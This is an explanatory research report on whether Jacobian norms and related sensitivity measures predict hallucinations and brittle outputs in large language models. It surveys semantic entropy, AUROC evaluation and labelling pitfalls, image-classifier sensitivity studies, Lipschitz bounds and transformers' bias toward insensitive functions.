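# Whether local sensitivity or Jacobian norm predicts hallucination and brittle outputs in large language models

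## What is being measured and what it is meant to predict

According to one proposal, a large language model is more reliable at points where small changes to its input or internal state barely change its output. If so, the size of the model's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives at one point, could flag false or fragile answers before anyone checks them.

A sensitivity score is practical because it needs no reference answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a Jacobian norm to compute a safety margin around each next-word prediction, and they argue that good prompts widen this margin. In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the error in a long answer to how fast small deviations grow from one step to the next.

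The proposal contains three separate claims: that an answer at a sensitive point is likely to change, that it is likely to be false, and that sensitivity carries information beyond the probability the model already gives the answer. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, an experiment that rewords prompts and counts changed answers tests the first claim but may not test the second.

### From tokens to probabilities

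A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Because the layers mix information across positions, the final layer's hidden state at the last position depends on the whole prompt.

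Only a short calculation remains. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the model multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by an output matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The result, $z = Wh$, is a list of raw scores called logits. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities:

$$o_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model appends one token to the text and runs again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

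### The Jacobian and its norms

A toy function with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show what a Jacobian is. Let $y_1 = 3x_1$ and $y_2 = 2x_1^2 + 5x_2$. The Jacobian holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input, with one row per output. At $x_1 = 1$ it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both inputs rise by 0.01, this table predicts a rise of 0.03 in $y_1$ and 0.09 in $y_2$. The true rise in $y_2$ is 0.0902, so the prediction is good for a step this small.

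A norm boils the table down to one number. The Frobenius norm sums all the squared entries and takes the root: $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16 + 25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. The spectral norm is the largest stretch in any direction, and it equals the root of the largest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$. Here

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. The function reaches that stretch when both inputs move by the same amount. When they move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the stretch is only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The Frobenius norm pools both directions (45 + 5 = 50) and the spectral norm keeps the worse one. A researcher interested in random noise therefore has reason to prefer the first, and one worried about the most damaging nudge has reason to prefer the second.

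Both norms are computed at a single point. At $x_1 = 0$ the entry 4 becomes 0 and the norms fall to 5.83 and 5, so the function is flatter there than at $x_1 = 1$. A Lipschitz constant instead describes a whole region, as the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in it. A small Jacobian norm at one prompt does not limit that ratio elsewhere.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) notes that there is no single definition of a "large" matrix, and measures the Jacobian of a softmax by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Two papers that both report "Jacobian size" may therefore have computed different quantities.

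### Which Jacobian

They may also have taken derivatives of different functions. "The Jacobian of a language model" is ambiguous unless we specify which input varies and which output we measure. The sizes below are for a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 4,000-dimensional vectors and a 50-token prompt.

| What moves | What responds | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the whole prompt | Logits for the next token | 20 billion |
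| Last hidden state | Probabilities for the next token | 400 million |
| Hidden state at one generation step | Hidden state at the next step | 16 million per step |

The Jacobian from embeddings to logits covers every layer and comes closest to the everyday meaning of "sensitive to the input". Liu and colleagues instead use the Jacobian from the last hidden state to the probabilities, which covers only one matrix multiplication and a softmax. Its norm doesn't measure how far a change of prompt would move the hidden state. The two measures can disagree. Once one token holds nearly all the probability, the softmax hardly responds to changes in the logits, so the norm from embeddings to logits can be large while the norm from hidden state to probabilities is small.

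*False Fixed Points* (2025) uses the step-to-step version, treating generation as a repeated update of a hidden state and defining $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$. The paper acknowledges that commercial interfaces usually do not expose these matrices. Zeng and colleagues also use step-wise Jacobians and add an "inference Jacobian", which measures how the average meaning of the sampled answers changes when the internal state is disturbed. They call direct step-wise computation intractable for models with billions of parameters, so their experiment scores answers with a proxy and computes no Jacobians.

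All of these measures hold the model's parameters fixed. The gradient with respect to parameters instead holds the input fixed and measures how the loss, the quantity that training minimises, would change if the parameters changed. Some detectors use this gradient. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes one of them. The "flat" and "sharp" in its title describe the loss surface over the parameters. Elsewhere in this report, "flat" and "steep" describe the mapping from input to output unless the text names the loss surface.

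Discrete tokens pose a further difficulty. A user can replace "film" with "movie", but can't type a token that lies a thousandth of the way from one to the other. A derivative describes movement through the gaps between token embeddings, whereas swapping a word jumps from one embedding to another, and the linear prediction worsens as the jump gets longer. Zeng and colleagues assume, for their own map, that the remaining error is at most proportional to the square of the step, so a step ten times as long may leave an error a hundred times as large. Liew and colleagues choose continuous noise over paraphrase because they want to explore the immediate neighbourhood of a prompt. Only experiments can settle whether results from that neighbourhood carry over to edits that people actually make.

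### Hallucination, unstable and stable error, brittleness

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or that lacks support in the source it should follow. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The word has one D, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

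The same paper gives a clear example of unstable error, a wrong answer that changes when the model runs again. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The real date is in autumn. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such answers confabulations, which it defines as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

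A stable error is a wrong answer that a model repeats with high confidence, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia every time it is asked. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) defines an error as "self-consistent" when the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, mean the same thing. A single sample with a different meaning puts the error in the other category, so the classification depends partly on the number of samples and the temperature. Stable errors need not come from a lack of knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) reports high-certainty hallucinations on questions for which its tests indicate that the model has the correct knowledge.

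Liew and colleagues define stability differently. They use "stubborn hallucination" for a false answer whose output probabilities barely change under small random perturbations of the embeddings. Such an error has low output sensitivity by definition, as does a well-learned fact, and Liew and colleagues conclude that output probability and entropy cannot separate the two. Whether sensitivity can predict falsehood therefore depends heavily on how common these errors are.

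Brittleness is a change in the answer after a change in the prompt that should not matter. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy ranged from 54% to 93% depending only on the order of the worked examples in the prompt. A brittle answer may be correct under the user's wording, and a false answer, such as the Sydney one, could stay the same under every rewording.

### Semantic entropy

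Researchers who propose a Jacobian norm as an error detector must compare it with semantic entropy, the usual alternative. Plain entropy over token sequences counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so it overstates the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure as sampling several answers to one question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which researchers check with a second model.

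In the simplest variant, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability $p_k$ of a group is its share of the samples:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If ten samples split into groups of seven, two and one, $H$ is about 0.80. For ten samples, $H$ ranges from 0 when all agree to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ when all differ. Kalai's three birthdays all differ, so $H$ is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, the maximum for three samples.

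The grouping can mistakenly separate correct answers. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1998 but included the day in only some of its answers. The procedure put the answers with and without the day in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Semantic entropy is computed from answers sampled repeatedly from the same prompt, whereas a Jacobian describes how the output changes when the prompt or hidden state changes slightly. A model could split its probability evenly between two answers and keep that split under small changes, which would mean high entropy and low sensitivity. The two measures are therefore distinct in principle, although both may rise together in practice. An exact Jacobian also requires access to the model's internals, while the simple variant of semantic entropy needs only the text of the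 answers.

### How researchers score a detector

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.1 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.3 and 0.9. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off, so it does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise at any particular one.

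Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for plain entropy. But when Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B with science questions, it scored 0.88 on unstable errors and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on stable ones.

An AUROC also depends on labels, because someone or something must decide which answers are wrong. Researchers seldom read thousands of answers themselves, and they use three substitutes:

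- Word overlap compares the answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, the common choice, looks for the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order.
- Embedding similarity encodes both texts as vectors and measures how close the vectors are.
- A judge model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict.

The first two give a graded score, so researchers must also pick a threshold. Santilli and colleagues found published ROUGE thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 1.0.

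Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much the choice of labelling method matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B between 3,600 and 4,150 questions from each of three standard datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD). For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1.0 for the detectors and one at temperature 0.1 for grading. They labelled each graded answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In the judge's labels, they counted refusals as hallucinations.

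Two of their examples show how word overlap fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence saying that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. Only one word matches the reference, "1813", so the score is about 0.15 and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. Another model answer gave "23 episodes" where the reference has "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. By the same arithmetic, no answer longer than five words can pass at this threshold when the reference is a single word.

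Any detector that tracks length scores higher when judged against labels like these. The AUROCs below are for Mistral on NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens, and Eigenscore measures the spread of hidden states across samples.

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
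| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Under word-overlap labels, counting tokens beats every method in the table. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity's score falls by 45.9% when the judge's labels replace word overlap, but that percentage is relative to the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the fall is 31%. The change also varies by model. For Llama, semantic entropy's average score rose slightly, from 0.751 under word overlap to 0.760 under the judge. A likely reason is that Mistral's answers were wordier. On NQ-Open, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct under word overlap and 39.0% under the judge, compared with 24.2% and 43.2% for Llama.

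Janiak and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly by duplicating sentences in Mistral's outputs, which adds words but no facts. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy correlated with it at 0.44 and 0.63, respectively.

In their human check, three annotators rated 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with the judge far more than with ROUGE (agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.14). But the team had picked cases in which the two labels conflicted, so the check shows which label to trust when they disagree but not how often ROUGE is wrong overall.

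The evidence conflicts on whether length still predicts errors once the labels are sound. With five worked examples in the prompt and judge labels, Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of the ten samples scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors on four models and four datasets, and found that length ranked last under judge labels. Both groups recommend using a judge model to label answers. Santilli and colleagues also prove that label errors systematically favour some detectors over others when they share a cause with a detector's score, such as length, but favour none when they are unrelated to the score. A sensitivity score that adds up contributions over the tokens of an answer would be open to this bias.

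Better labels do not remove every problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on tasks where the model must answer from retrieved documents, and found that asking a model to judge the answer was competitive with specialised methods. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that all the detectors it analysed fell close to chance on data unlike the data used to develop them.

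## Jacobian norms and test error in image classifiers

The idea that a flat model is a reliable one predates large language models. It comes from research on why image classifiers that are equally accurate on their training images differ in accuracy on new ones. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek that used only synthetic data. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), by Novak, Bahri and colleagues at Google Brain, was the first large test. Liu and colleagues cite that study, among others, for their safety margin.

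### The 2018 experiments

According to classical theory, a network with more parameters should overfit more, yet large networks often do better on new data than small ones. Novak and colleagues wanted a measure of complexity that matched what happens in practice. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The training images came from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small colour photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. The networks ranged in width from 1 to 65,536 units and in depth from 2 to 65 layers, and the study covered five activation functions and five training algorithms.

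The main comparison includes only the 2,160 networks with perfect training accuracy on CIFAR10 and the 2,097 with at least 99.9% training accuracy on CIFAR100. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so for a network with perfect training accuracy it equals the error rate on test images.

The team measured sensitivity by differentiating the class probabilities with respect to the pixels. A CIFAR10 image cropped to 24 by 24 pixels has 1,728 colour values, so the Jacobian has 10 rows and 1,728 columns. They averaged its Frobenius norm over the test images to get one number per network, which can be computed without labels. Adding random noise of small variance $\epsilon$ to every colour value changes the probabilities by a squared distance of about $\epsilon \lVert J \rVert_F^2$ on average.

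A separate experiment measured how the norm varies with distance from the training data. The team trained a 20-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 128 different random starts, then moved the input around ellipses in pixel space. The norm dropped sharply near each training image on an ellipse through three of them, but stayed uniform on an ellipse through random locations. Between training images, the function was less stable when the images showed different digits than when they showed the same one. These results fit the intuition that a model is flat where it has learned something and steep elsewhere, but they may not carry over to language models. The points far from the data were blends of digits or random pixels, whereas a question that a language model can't answer may look just like one that it can.

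The team also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. True labels, shifted and flipped copies of the training images, ReLU activations (which pass positive values and zero out negative ones) and small training batches each reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm. When the team pooled networks of all designs, the norm correlated with the gap on every dataset. A rival measure, the number of times the network switches from one linear piece to another, failed this last test because it depended strongly on the number of units.

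Later work found similar patterns in other architectures. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) tested convolutional networks and vision transformers of increasing width. Test error peaked at about the width where a network could just fit its whole training set, then fell again, and the average spectral norm of the Jacobian followed the same curve. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023), the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap both shrank as regularisation got stronger.

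Gamba and colleagues also point out that an untrained network has a norm close to zero and guesses at random. Its norm has to grow as it fits the data. A low norm is therefore a good sign only among networks that have already learned the task.

### Single test images

All of these correlations compare networks, and each network contributes one average. A hallucination detector must instead compare answers from the same network. Novak and colleagues came closest to that in a smaller experiment, where they plotted the Jacobian norm at individual test images against the cross-entropy loss $l = -\log p_y$. Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

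For each dataset, the paper plots the Jacobian norms of five networks on 1,000 test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The paper calls the norm "a promising quantity" for confidence estimation and leaves this use to future research.

Their appendix explains both observations. Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities and $f$ the logits. By the chain rule,

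$$J = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The first factor comes from the softmax, and the second is the Jacobian of the logits. If there are ten classes and the gradient of every logit has roughly the same length, $\sqrt{M}$, at every input, then the row of $J$ for the correct class has a length between about 1.05 and 1.41 times $\sqrt{M}\,p_y(1-p_y)$.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy loss | $p_y(1-p_y)$ |
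|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0099 |

The first and last rows have the same sensitivity, although one prediction is right and the other is badly wrong. The norm of the full matrix also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread over the incorrect classes. If the correct class gets 1% and the other nine classes share the remainder evenly, the approximation gives a norm about 27 times that of an image with 99% on the correct class. If a single wrong class takes the remaining 99%, the norm is as small as for an equally confident correct answer.

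### What the norm adds to confidence

The softmax factor depends only on the network's own probabilities, not on which class is correct. If the logit Jacobian has about the same size everywhere, the norm adds no information beyond those probabilities. With two classes and a top probability of $q$, the norm is then proportional to $q(1-q)$, which falls steadily as $q$ rises from 0.5 to 1. Sorting images from largest to smallest norm therefore gives the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest confidence, so the two detectors have identical AUROCs.

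The assumption of constant logit gradients is only approximate, but Novak and colleagues' measurements on 1,000 test images with one CIFAR10 network agreed with their bounds. Any extra information would have to come from the logit Jacobian, which might, for instance, be larger at wrong answers than at right answers of equal confidence. Novak and colleagues did not test this, or compare the norm with the obvious alternative, the network's highest class probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had already established as a benchmark. In that paper's experiments, the highest probability distinguished errors from correct answers clearly better than chance.

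Larger changes to the input may reveal more than a derivative can. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) describes two images that a classifier labels with confidence close to 1, one correctly and one wrongly. The classifier's probabilities stayed consistent across transformations of the first image but varied across transformations of the second. A derivative taken after the softmax would be tiny for both.

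### Output sensitivity and test loss

Forouzesh and colleagues measured sensitivity from the logits, before the softmax, without computing derivatives. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image, recorded the change in the logits, and averaged that change over the classes. Their sensitivity measure, $S$, is the variance of this average over images and noise draws.

They justified it with the split of prediction error into bias and variance. If someone retrains a network from many random starts, bias is the error of the average prediction and variance is the scatter around it. The authors assumed, among other things, that the weights are independent and normally distributed, and derived that the scatter is proportional to $S$. They then neglected the bias, because their networks had almost no training loss, and arrived at

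$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot S\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $L$ is the test loss, $K$ the number of classes, and $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared sizes of the inputs and the noise. The authors themselves call the approximation crude. It ties sensitivity to errors on which retrained networks disagree, and it leaves out the errors that they share.

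The experiments nevertheless matched the prediction closely. The team trained convolutional networks of many sizes, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, on 1,000 CIFAR10 images and tested them on the full test set. The logarithms of $S$ and of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Fully connected networks that predicted Boston house prices also followed the expected trend.

A harder comparison used only VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34, with test accuracies of up to 87%.

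| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm after the softmax | 0.116 |
| Jacobian norm before the softmax | 0.414 |
| Noise sensitivity after the softmax | 0.381 |
| Noise sensitivity before the softmax | 0.648 |

The measure from the 2018 study ranked last. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute this to confident errors, which have tiny Jacobian norms that misleadingly suggest good generalisation. Novak and colleagues had reported the opposite in a footnote, without showing the data, finding that the logit Jacobian was the weaker predictor. The two teams studied different architectures and predicted different quantities. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but greatly increases the cross-entropy loss from every confident mistake, so a measure that reflects the scale of the logits has an advantage when the target is loss.

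The 2020 study also measured sensitivity before training and found that it predicted the loss after training. This worked only if the initial weights came from a standard normal distribution and the networks used no regularisation. The usual initialisation schemes deliberately equalise sensitivity across widths, which removes the signal. For a fully connected ReLU network with $D$ inputs, $M$ layers of $H$ units and $K$ outputs, the authors derive

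$$S = \frac{D}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^M \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

This formula doesn't depend on the images or their labels. Sensitivity measured before training can help a designer choose an architecture, but it can't predict which answers the trained network will get wrong, because the network hasn't learned anything about the images yet.

The relation was poor for ResNets trained on only 1,000 images, and also early in training, when bias is too large to neglect. $S$ also cannot capture the effect of random labels, because it is computed without labels.

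The most telling failure of sensitivity was in predicting the number of mistakes. For four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST, $S$ had a correlation of 0.958 with test loss but −0.757 with classification error, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. After temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy, the correlation with loss fell to 0.841 and the correlation with classification error rose to 0.087. This was a small experiment on an easy task, but classification error is a closer equivalent to hallucination than test loss is, because whether an answer is a hallucination depends on whether it is wrong.

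### From images to language

Novak and colleagues attribute their correlation to the flatness of the true classification function for natural images, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight change to its pixels. They warn against extending the result to tasks where this may not hold, such as weather forecasting. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adds that researchers chose the components of modern networks largely by their performance on vision tasks, and that the resulting preference for simple functions can hurt performance on other tasks. In language, a small change to a question can change its correct answer. For example, replacing 1960 with 1968 in a question about who won the American presidential election should change the answer from Kennedy to Nixon.

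Pixels, unlike words, can change gradually. Theoretical work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, often uses average sensitivity, a measure suited to discrete tokens. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) describes it as the expected change in the output when one token changes. The image experiments do not show whether a model with a small Jacobian norm also has low average sensitivity.

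Each image in these datasets has one correct label from a fixed list, but a correct answer in words can take many forms. For example, a model might split its first-token probability evenly between "Paris" and "The" and name the right city either way. The softmax factor would then be large, even though the probability isn't split between different answers.

A classifier also produces its output in one pass, so the image studies did not have to combine Jacobians from many steps. Gamba and colleagues report similar observations for machine translation and images, but they compare models of different sizes rather than individual translations.

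Finally, the image studies measure test error against labels from the same source as the training labels. Internet text repeats many false claims, so a language model that has learned a common misconception will predict similar text well, and by the same standard its answer would count as correct.

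## What theory says about flatness and truth

Flatness can guarantee that a model's answer is stable, whether the answer is true or false. If the top answer leads by a wide margin and the model's scores can't change quickly as the input changes, no small enough change to the input can alter that answer.

### A radius within which the answer cannot change

Let $m$ be the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the logits in a ball around the prompt. Moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the list of logits by at most $Kr$. The gap closes fastest when the top logit falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, which closes it by at most $\sqrt{2}Kr$. The top answer therefore can't change as long as

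$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

With a gap of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the radius is about 0.21.

The formula requires the Lipschitz constant over the whole ball, which equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere inside it. A detector usually has only the norm at the prompt, which may be smaller. If the norm is 2 at the prompt and 10 a short distance away, dividing by the local value gives a radius of 1.06, which is five times too large.

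Finding the true constant is hard for a transformer, mainly because of attention. In this operation, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that come from a softmax over dot products. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their one-dimensional proof sets one input, $x_i$, to zero. All its dot products are then zero, so it gives equal weight to all $N$ positions, and the derivative of its output with respect to $x_i$ is

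$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $a$ comes from the learned weights and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the inputs. If $a = 1$ and the inputs are 0, $s$ and $-s$, the derivative is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$.

A model has finitely many possible inputs, so real inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. For bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a bound on the local Lipschitz constant that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. In measurements on two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, the constant grew only as the fourth root on ordinary text but reached the square-root rate on specially constructed inputs. A text sixteen times as long would therefore double the constant in the ordinary case and quadruple it in the worst case.

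These results cover one attention layer. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid bound for the whole stack, but usually a very loose one. For 32 layers with a constant of 2 each, the bound is about 4.3 billion, so the guaranteed radius for a gap of 3 is less than a billionth, which is far too small to include any other prompt. In practice, researchers have to use local norms and treat the radius as an estimate.

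### From "does not change" to "is true"

Connecting flatness with truth requires an empirical assumption about how training shapes a network. When a fact appears in the training data in hundreds of wordings, training pushes the model towards the same answer each time, so its mapping may be flat across the region those wordings cover. The model's answer about a fact that appears only once might instead depend on incidental details of phrasing. Flatness would then be a sign of knowledge. This assumption is plausible, but it does not follow from the radius formula.

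A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital is flat but wrong, and it may have become flat by training on many texts that make the same mistake.

A simple construction shows that no Jacobian norm can rule out such cases. Suppose a model correctly answers "Canberra", and each city's name is a single token. Swapping the two rows of the output matrix that produce the logits for "Canberra" and "Sydney" makes the model say "Sydney" wherever it used to say "Canberra". This swaps two rows of the Jacobian, which changes neither its Frobenius norm nor its spectral norm, and the margin also stays the same. The altered model therefore gets the capital wrong with the same sensitivity as the original at every prompt. If flatness predicts truth in real models, it must be because of the training data and what networks tend to learn from it.

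### Why a correct model must be steep somewhere

A model can also be too flat to be right. Take the earlier pair of questions about the 1960 and 1968 American presidential elections, and suppose that their embeddings are 0.5 apart. A model that is certain of both correct answers gives "Kennedy" a probability of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the reverse for "Nixon". The distance between these two lists of probabilities is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, so

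$$K \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}}{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could give the two correct answers an average probability of at most 68%.

This bound applies between the prompts, and the mapping can still be flat at both of them. Suppose the probability of "Nixon" follows an S-shaped curve along the straight line between them, $p(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-40(t - 0.25)})$, where $t$ is the distance from the 1960 prompt, and "Kennedy" has the remaining probability.

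| Position | Probability of "Nixon" | Rate of change along the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 prompt ($t = 0$) | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| Midpoint ($t = 0.25$) | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| 1968 prompt ($t = 0.5$) | 0.99995 | 0.003 |

Nobody can type the midpoint, and at the prompts people can type, this accurate model looks almost perfectly flat. So would a model that answered "Kennedy" to both questions. We can't tell the two models apart from a derivative at either prompt, but we can by asking both questions.

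### Rescaling the embeddings

The Jacobian norm also depends on the scale of a model's embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by 10 and divide the matrix applied to them by 10, the products are unchanged, so the model gives the same output for every prompt. But a step of a given length in embedding space now has a tenth of its former effect, so the Jacobian norm is ten times smaller. (In a transformer, skip connections carry the embeddings past the first layer, so later layers need matching corrections.) The model is no more robust, because the distances between tokens have grown by the same factor as the safe radius.

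Uniform rescaling makes comparing raw norms between models meaningless, but it preserves the ranking of prompts within one model and therefore the AUROC. Rescaling coordinates separately can change the ranking too. Suppose a one-row Jacobian is $(3, 0)$ at one prompt and $(0, 2)$ at another, so the first prompt looks more sensitive. If we multiply the first coordinate of the vectors by 3 and divide the weights applied to it by 3, the norms become 1 and 2, which reverses the order without changing the model's behaviour.

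This is possible in many real models at the last hidden state, where the network multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain just before applying a separate output matrix. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by measuring each step relative to the coordinate's typical spread, or by using distances between actual tokens.

### What transformers find easy to learn

Theory shows that transformers are biased toward insensitive functions. Most of this work concerns functions on bit strings, where a function's sensitivity at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness. A function's average sensitivity is the mean of its sensitivity over all strings of length $n$.

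| Function | What it computes | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | $n$ |
| MAJORITY | Whether ones outnumber zeros | Proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 |

A transformer can represent PARITY in principle, but training one to compute it on long strings is very difficult. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why. Attention averages over all positions, so flipping one bit typically shifts the average by only about $1/n$. The network must amplify this shift to change its answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which magnifies differences when that deviation is tiny. But the amount of magnification is then very sensitive to the parameters.

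Hahn and Rofin proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes PARITY on long inputs, tiny random changes to its parameters will, on average, change its output substantially. With outputs of +1 and −1, the expected squared change approaches at least 1, the same as if an output of +1 or −1 became 0. A steep input-output mapping therefore implies a sharp loss surface. The theorem does not establish the converse, that a sharp loss surface implies a steep mapping. In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY and hardly at all for the other functions tested.

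Another of their experiments counts against the assumption that flatness marks knowledge. They generated random functions on 10-bit strings, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had each model label all 1,024. Because the true labels were random, the models had no basis for their answers on strings they had not seen. The learned functions were still less sensitive, or flatter, than the true ones, and the models with the least training data were the least sensitive.

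That is a toy problem, and Hahn and Rofin caution that their results do not by themselves imply anything about real-world generalisation. Their theorem also covers only the limit of long inputs, functions with a single output, and encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained on corrupted input bits. They failed to learn certain functions and instead converged on less sensitive ones that predict well from noisy inputs.

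Because average sensitivity can hide variation between strings, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole distribution. It considers a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ dimensions and random parameters, without the small constant that usually prevents division by zero in layer normalisation. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large $N$, such a transformer has at least $N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$ strings of length $N$ at which no single bit flip changes the output. FIRST has no such strings, because flipping the first bit always changes its output, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute FIRST once the inputs are long enough.

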